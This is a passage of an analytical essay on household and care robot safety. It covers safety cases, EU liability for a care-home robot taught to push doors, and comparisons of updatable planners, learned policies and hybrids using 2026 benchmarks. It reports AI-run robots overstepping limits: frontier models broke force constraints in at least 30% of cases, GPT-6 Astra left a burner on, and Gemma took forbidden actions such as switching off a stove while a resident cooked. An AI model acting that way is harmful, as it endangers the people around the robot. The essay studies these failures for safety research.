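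Some failures become visible only in use. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which people keep up to date with data from the running system. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, similarly attaches measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. Suppose the safety case for a door-pushing rule assumes at most one hard contact with a person in 10,000 pushes, and the robot records three in its first 2,000. If the assumption were true, the chance of three or more would be only about 0.1%, so staff should suspend the rule and investigate.

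Indicators like these are weak because they change only after the robot hits someone, and only if it detects the contact. If its sensors can't distinguish a person from a stiff hinge, the count stays at zero even when the robot hits people, and each further push makes the safety case look stronger.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case, completed the year before, was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A care home whose robot has worked well for two years could easily make the same assumption. An independent reviewer would help, as would asking staff how the new rule could hurt someone.

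The Machinery Regulation does not require a safety case in this form. Its mandatory logs could supply some of the data for one, but it requires them only so that authorities can check compliance. It does not require anyone to review them for early signs of trouble.

### A care worker teaches a robot to push doors

Suppose a care home buys a robot in spring 2027 to deliver meals and laundry. Residents often shut their doors, so a care worker teaches the robot to push them open. If it pushes open 40 doors a day and someone is standing close behind one in 1,000, it will push a door towards someone about every 25 days. One day a door knocks a resident over and she breaks her hip.

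Who should have assessed the change depends on how it came about:

| Situation | Who must assess the change under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| The maker sells door teaching as a feature | The maker, before the sale |
| The maker did not foresee the change, and making it safe requires a new sensor in the safety system | The care home, as the new manufacturer |
| The maker did not foresee the change, but an ordinary software fix would make it safe | Probably nobody |

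If door teaching is a feature of the robot, the worker has not made a substantial modification, because the maker planned for such changes. The maker should also have foreseen that users would forget about people behind doors, because about half the participants in an early test of iRoPro, the system for teaching by demonstration, made a similar mistake.

If the change is a substantial modification, the "natural or legal person" who made it takes on the manufacturer's duties. This is probably the care home, since the worker was doing her job, though the regulation does not specifically address employees. Few care homes could prepare a manufacturer's technical documentation, so in practice the home would need to hire a specialist or remove the rule. Someone who makes such a change to their own robot for private use does not take on these duties.

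The third row is the most worrying, because a change that needs only a software fix is also the easiest to make. The maker may still be at fault if its software let staff add a dangerous rule, since the regulation requires the design to prevent this. As an employer, the care home must also assess risks to its workers, and national care and negligence law generally requires it to take reasonable care of residents. Neither duty requires the full assessment that a manufacturer would have to carry out.

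The Machinery Regulation does not cover who must compensate the resident. She could claim against the care home for negligence, for example because nobody tested the rule or because managers let any member of staff change the robot. Employers are usually liable for mistakes that employees make in their work, so the care worker is unlikely to pay personally.

The resident could also claim against the maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. She would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. A robot that accepts a rule that lets it push doors without checking for people may well be defective. The maker would have a stronger defence if the care home had bypassed a lock or ignored a clear warning.

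Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product can also count as its manufacturer, but where product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. If the change needed only a software fix, the care home would therefore probably avoid this stricter liability too, and the resident would have to show that the home had been negligent.

The care home and the maker can remove much of this uncertainty before the sale. The maker can specify which kinds of rule staff may teach, test the robot with typical mistakes in those rules, and block any other rule until its engineers have reviewed it. US regulators already accept a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, where the maker gets advance approval for a defined set of changes and the tests each one must pass. For the care home's robot, the maker could let staff teach new routes and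 rooms but require its own approval for any rule that lets the robot push something a person might be standing behind.

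## The case for updatable planners and the objections to it

The care worker's robot would have been safer if nobody could have taught it to push doors. But staff would also want to tell it about a wet floor, or about a resident who has started walking the corridor at night, and a robot that can't accept such information is dangerous in other ways. The argument that updatable planners are safer on balance has five premises:

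1. Designers cannot list every event that a robot will meet among people.
2. A robot whose world model lacks an event either acts on a false model or stops.
3. Neither response is always safe.
4. Someone on the spot often has the missing knowledge and can supply it sooner than the maker can.
5. If the model is explicit, people or programs can check a change before the robot acts on it.

So, other things being equal, a robot with an updatable planner is safer than one without.

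The premises don't quite establish this conclusion, because wrong corrections cause harm too. Suppose a share *q* of corrections are right, each preventing an average harm *B*. The rest are wrong, each causing an average harm *H* unless a check catches it, and checks catch a share *c* of them. Updating then reduces harm if

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *c*) × *H*

To take an invented example, suppose 90% of corrections are right, but a wrong one does 20 times as much harm as a right one prevents. The checks then have to catch more than 55% of the wrong ones for corrections to prevent more harm than they cause. Premises 1 to 3 give reasons to think that *B* is large, premise 4 that *q* is high, and premise 5 that *c* is high. Most of the objections are doubts about one of these numbers.

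### How much designers can foresee

Designers don't need to list every event, only the kinds that hurt people, and there are far fewer of those. In several well-known failures, somebody already knew that this kind of event happened. Uber's operators had encountered people crossing mid-block long before the crash in Tempe, so the obvious remedy was for the maker to engineer the system better.

This is a good reason to expect more of makers, but it doesn't refute premise 1, because each new building adds surprises. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's open model Gemma ran a simulated household robot in one main house and then in ten other homes. A scripted program could complete all 174 combinations of home and task in the test. Gemma completed 42.0% of them, but would have completed 60.3% if its result on each task in the main house had held in every home. It passed 11 tasks in the main house and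 failed 9 of those in at least one other home.

Robot makers should test in more homes, but those tests can still miss rare hazards. If one home in 500 has a particular hazard, a test in 100 homes has only an 18% chance of including it.

### When a wrong model does little harm

A robot can often cope with something its planner doesn't represent. For instance, a motion planner steers around an unlisted chair. Premise 2 therefore holds only for events that the robot's other layers can't handle.

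Engineers can also make a robot too weak to hurt anyone, even if its model of the world is wrong. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½ × mass × speed². A 60 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s has 67.5 joules, while a 10 kg robot at 0.25 m/s has about 0.3, roughly 200 times less. With a wrong model, the smaller robot bumps into someone's ankle. This protection works even against hazards nobody has thought of. For a robot that only vacuums floors, it is probably enough, and an updatable planner would add little safety.

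However, many kinds of harm require almost no force. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra ran a robot in a simulated apartment. The robot left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes, let a sink overflow, and left a burner on until an egg charred. A light, slow robot could do all of these things, or bring someone the wrong medicine. Stopping does not always solve the problem either, as the Cruise and Waymo cases showed. Force limits also rule out some of the most useful work, such as helping a patient out of bed.

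### Local users and fleet-wide updates

Premise 4 looks weakest when users are untrained. In the 2012 pilot with a robot that had to get through closed doors, only half of the instructions contained a recognisable precondition or effect. A robot's maker has engineers, test facilities and data from many robots, and can send one tested correction to all of them. Physical Intelligence, which develops learned policies, writes in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that it can rapidly update the models behind its online service.

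Suppose 1,000 robots need the same correction. If each robot's user supplies it and 5% of users get it wrong, 50 robots end up with a bad rule. If the maker supplies it and has a 0.5% chance of getting it wrong, the average is 5 robots with a bad rule, but there is a 1-in-200 chance that all 1,000 have one. Makers can reduce this risk by trying the update on a few robots first.

Buying robots from several makers may spread the risk less than one would hope. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found that learned policies with different designs failed at similar rates and in similar ways, possibly because they had all been fine-tuned on the same dataset.

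The better reply to the objection is that the maker often can't know what the user knows. An engineer at headquarters can't see that the floor outside room 4 is wet, and it may be dry by the time a report reaches them. Premise 4 is therefore strong for facts and temporary restrictions. It is much weaker for general action rules, because whether a door needs clear space behind it doesn't depend on who owns the robot. Makers should supply such rules wherever they can.

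Sometimes the person present is also an expert. In one of the real-robot tests with GPT-6 Astra, a pair of robot hands failed to grasp an object in all three attempts, but succeeded in all three when using grasping scripts written by a person. The sample is tiny, but a person could clearly provide the missing knowledge.

### Hazards that nobody has described

A check covers only the hazards someone has put into it, which is a problem for premise 5. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives an example from BEHAVIOR-1K, a widely used set of simulated household activities. The goal for cooking bacon doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove. It also counts bacon as cooked once it has passed a certain temperature, so burnt bacon counts too. If designers used this goal to test updates, a rule that left the stove on would pass.

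The researchers sketch a better specification, with rules that apply throughout the task and for some time afterwards. For example, a burner that is on with nothing on it must be off within two minutes. A planner could check every future plan against this rule, but the rule exists only because someone anticipated that a burner might be left on while empty.

Simulated tests have a similar limit, but people watching them can notice problems they weren't looking for, such as a burning egg when no rule mentions eggs. An explicit model, however, lets a program search for a described hazard in plans that no test has covered.

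### Learned policies in unfamiliar homes

Learned policies are the main alternative to updatable planners because they may not need most of the updates that planners need. A policy has no list of objects, so nobody has to add a chair that was left out.

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is one of the strongest. It takes images from up to four cameras, including recent frames, and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". It may also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. From these it produces 50 small movements. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a new set based on newer images. On most of the company's robots that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so the policy in effect replans two or three times a second.

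Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. The policy also followed a high proportion of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. On a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, it folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who had never tried to fold a shirt with that robot succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control.

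Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if they finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

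Results depend heavily on what is unfamiliar. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that Google DeepMind's 2025 model of the same name scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on new actions, on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. The company's latest policy is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

These results weaken premise 2 considerably, because a learned policy may be able to handle an unlisted object. But learned policies also have gaps. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, none of the policies tested without extra training exceeded 30% on any task, and all of them failed when the object they needed was inside something else. In the simulated houses of *WorldEdge* (2026), five learned policies completed none of their tasks under a strict criterion that required every goal to hold for two seconds after the robot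 let go.

### General-purpose models that run robots

In the same simulated houses, the general-purpose model GPT-6.1-sol completed 90 of 149 tasks (60%). In 2026, models like this began to outperform specialised policies on many tests, although they were not built mainly for robots.

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 98% of trials on ten simulated tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, compared with 36% for π0.5. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that agents based on frontier models succeeded in 99.0% of trials on another set of simulated tasks, while programs written by human experts averaged 82.6%.

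GPT-6 Astra's results vary much more across tasks on RoboDojo, a harder benchmark for two-armed robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that it averaged 22.48%, about 3 points above the best public policy. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block, where no public policy exceeded 0.7%, but it never completed a mahjong task that one policy completed 90% of the time. In the tests that included the simulated apartment, it reached 81.9% on RoboDojo after studying demonstrations, with up to ten times the usual number of steps. Each attempt took more than three hours on average.

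That is possible because the simulated world waits while the model works. The same researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra on eight types of real robot, without demonstrations:

| Task on real robots | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Fold cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigate and search on a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Insert a plug | 0 of 11 |

On a humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single object-handling trial took over an hour. An operator held an emergency stop throughout all the tests.

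Slow decisions are themselves a safety problem. The egg in the simulated apartment charred partly because the model took eight seconds to decide to turn off the burner, while the pan kept heating. Such delays will probably shrink as models get faster. Keeping to a robot's limits is a separate problem. *ARC* (2026) describes tests by Google DeepMind in which every major frontier model of 2025 broke constraints, such as limits on force, in at least 30% of cases. Newer models may well do better.

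### How people correct a learned policy

People can correct a policy by talking to it, by showing it new examples or by having it retrained.

Talking to a robot is the quickest way to update its planner. Ai and colleagues had a person coach π0.7 through tasks that were not in its robot data, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, with instructions like "open the air fryer". They then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy to give these instructions instead. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this policy as with the human coach. So a spoken correction can become permanent without anyone writing a rule.

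But π0.7 also follows bad instructions. In one test, researchers told it to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, and it complied far more reliably than earlier models. That counted as a success in the test, since policies often ignore instructions that contradict their training data. It also means a careless user can mislead the robot more easily.

In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording an instruction without changing its meaning cut the success rate of a two-armed version of π0.5 by 64% relative to its normal level, almost as much as giving it no instruction at all (72%). A nurse who tells such a robot to keep away from a patient therefore can't be sure that her wording will work.

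New demonstrations are more dependable but slower. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a policy that adapts to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples. At two minutes each, 200 examples would take almost seven hours, which is too long when the hazard is already present. Demonstrations are also an awkward way to teach restraint. To stop a policy from pushing a door when someone is behind it, people would have to record the robot waiting at many doors. The examples would have to vary enough for the policy to learn to wait because of the person and not because of something else, such as the door's colour.

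Retraining changes the network itself. Physical Intelligence's service lets a robot's owner upload data, fine-tune a model on it and run the result over the internet. This can greatly improve the model, but the new data may also affect skills nobody meant to change.

When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to fold laundry, adding more data of mixed quality could make the policy worse if the examples weren't labeled for quality. With labels, the policy kept improving as they added data. They trained eight versions from scratch to make this comparison. They also acknowledge that their dataset is so large and varied that they can't say definitively which tasks the policy had already seen, which makes it hard to predict where a correction will carry over.

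The side effects of a correction are easier to trace in an explicit action model than in a neural network. A new precondition for pushing doors can invalidate only plans that push doors, and a program can find those plans. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many skills, so correcting one skill can change others, and engineers have to test those again. If a skill succeeds in all 300 trials of a test, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Testing 50 skills this way takes 15,000 trials after every correction.

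Researchers usually run far fewer trials. *Body and Soul* (2026), which describes a system that directs learned skills, measured the skills' reliability with 15 simulated trials of each of 65 basic tasks, or 975 per policy. That is enough to identify the bad skills, but a skill that succeeds in all 15 trials could still fail up to 18% of the time.

General-purpose models may narrow the gap between policies and planners, because they can rehearse an action before performing it. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that had to step on the pedal of a bin. Google's model first built a simulated copy of the bin and practised the step there. Rao gives no success rates, and the simulation can include only what the model has detected about the real bin. Still, rehearsal is a way to check an action without an action model written in advance.

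### What 99% reliability leaves

A success rate that sounds high can be far too low for a machine that acts all day. In the example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would be harmless, such as a missed grasp. Suppose one mistake in 1,000 could injure someone:

| Movements that go as intended | Mistakes per day | Average time between dangerous mistakes |
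|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10 days |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 days |
| 99.99% | 1 | 2.7 years |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 27 years |

Even 99.99% would not be enough for a large fleet. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that around 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. If all of them worked at that level, together they would make about 82 dangerous mistakes a day.

This arithmetic is a problem for both designs. Neither an explicit planner nor a user's edit to its rules can stop a gripper from slipping. The planner helps when mistakes share a cause. If 40 of the robot's 100 daily mistakes come from a false rule about doors, correcting that rule removes all 40. Dealing with the other 60 requires better hardware, better skills or a way to recover.

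If a robot makes 100 mistakes a day but notices and repairs 90% of them, 10 remain. GPT-6 Astra often recovered from failed grasps this way, which is why extra steps improved its results so much in simulation. But it couldn't undo a spill, and on real robots some failed attempts triggered a protective stop that ended the trial.

### An explicit planner that directs learned skills

Designers can combine the two approaches in a hybrid, where an explicit planner chooses the actions and learned skills carry them out. For the care-home robot, the planner would have a rule that the robot may push a door only if the space behind it is clear. One neural network would detect from camera images whether the space is clear, and another would control the push. Staff could edit the rule without retraining either network.

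Several recent systems have parts of this design. *PLanAR* (2026) describes each robot skill by its preconditions and effects, which a vision-language model uses to plan. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model builds the initial state from images, and explicit PDDL rules then determine which actions are possible. With these rules, fairly small open models outperformed larger ones that chose actions directly from images.

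The explicit part also seems to help robots finish long tasks. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call learned policies "brittle" in long procedures and use a graph of steps and conditions to guide them through jobs such as handling surgical instruments. In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a new training method and a symbolic plan that tracks the current step, and success on a real robot rose from 40% to 60%.

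Writing the action model by hand has always taken the most work, but this is changing. In *PDDL-ART*, Kamale and Berenson (2026) had a vision-language model write one from a single demonstration, a task description and a list of action names. The system then corrected errors in syntax, meaning and execution. It succeeded in 93.3% of trials on household and engine-maintenance tasks, compared with 78.3% for a vision-language model that planned without PDDL.

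Other hybrids have no explicit action model. In Google's commercial version, which Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, presented in July, a general planning model hands the movements to a learned policy. Tests with GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 on RoboDojo suggest that the handover has to go both ways:

| Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
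| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 acts without review | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews each movement that π0.5 proposes | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% |

Setting subgoals and leaving the rest to the policy worked no better than using the policy alone. The gain came from reviewing what the policy was about to do, so a hybrid needs execution monitoring as much as any other planner. Supervision doesn't always help, though. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a similar combination raised success from 26% to 48% on ten RoboDojo tasks but lowered it from 98% to 92% on RoboLab, where GPT-6 Astra did better alone. The combination sometimes failed where the learned policy alone had succeeded.

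The designs compare as follows on the points that matter for the argument:

| | Explicit planner | Learned policy | Hybrid with explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with events missing from its model or training (premise 2) | Rarely | Often, but unevenly | Often within a skill, rarely in the choice of skill |
| People on the spot can correct it (premise 4) | Yes, including its rules | By instruction, and lasting changes usually need training | Yes for the choice of actions, but movements need training |
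| People can check a change before use (premise 5) | Yes, for described hazards | Only by testing | Yes for the sequence of actions, but movements need testing |

A hybrid therefore satisfies premises 4 and 5 for decisions such as whether to push a door, but not for how hard the learned skill pushes it. A fixed force limit outside the skill could address the second problem. The network that detects whether the space is clear is a weaker point, because the rule is only as reliable as the network's output.

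### Safety comparisons that are missing

Almost all these results measure whether a robot finished its task. Kamale and Berenson, for example, compared success rates, not how often each system did something dangerous. A planner that finishes more tasks might be safer, but it might equally do more damage because it gives up less often.

*HomeLoop* comes closer by counting actions that the robot was forbidden to take. Gemma took no forbidden actions in the main house but took some in 15 runs in the other homes. In seven of the eight homes where researchers tried the relevant task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites another promising benchmark, OopsieVerse, whose simulator tracks damage. But neither benchmark compares a robot that people can update with one they can't.

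A fair comparison would put both kinds of planner on the same robot, with the same skills, and expose them to the same surprises. Ordinary users would have to supply the corrections, including wrong ones. If the researchers chose only correct updates, the comparison would not test the main objection. It should also include a learned policy that users can instruct.

Such a study would have to be large because serious harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one harmful event in 1,000 tasks and two in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 tasks for each design. Near misses, such as a door starting to open while someone is standing behind it, would be more practical to count. If these happened in 2% of tasks with one design and 4% with the other, about 1,140 tasks for each would be enough.
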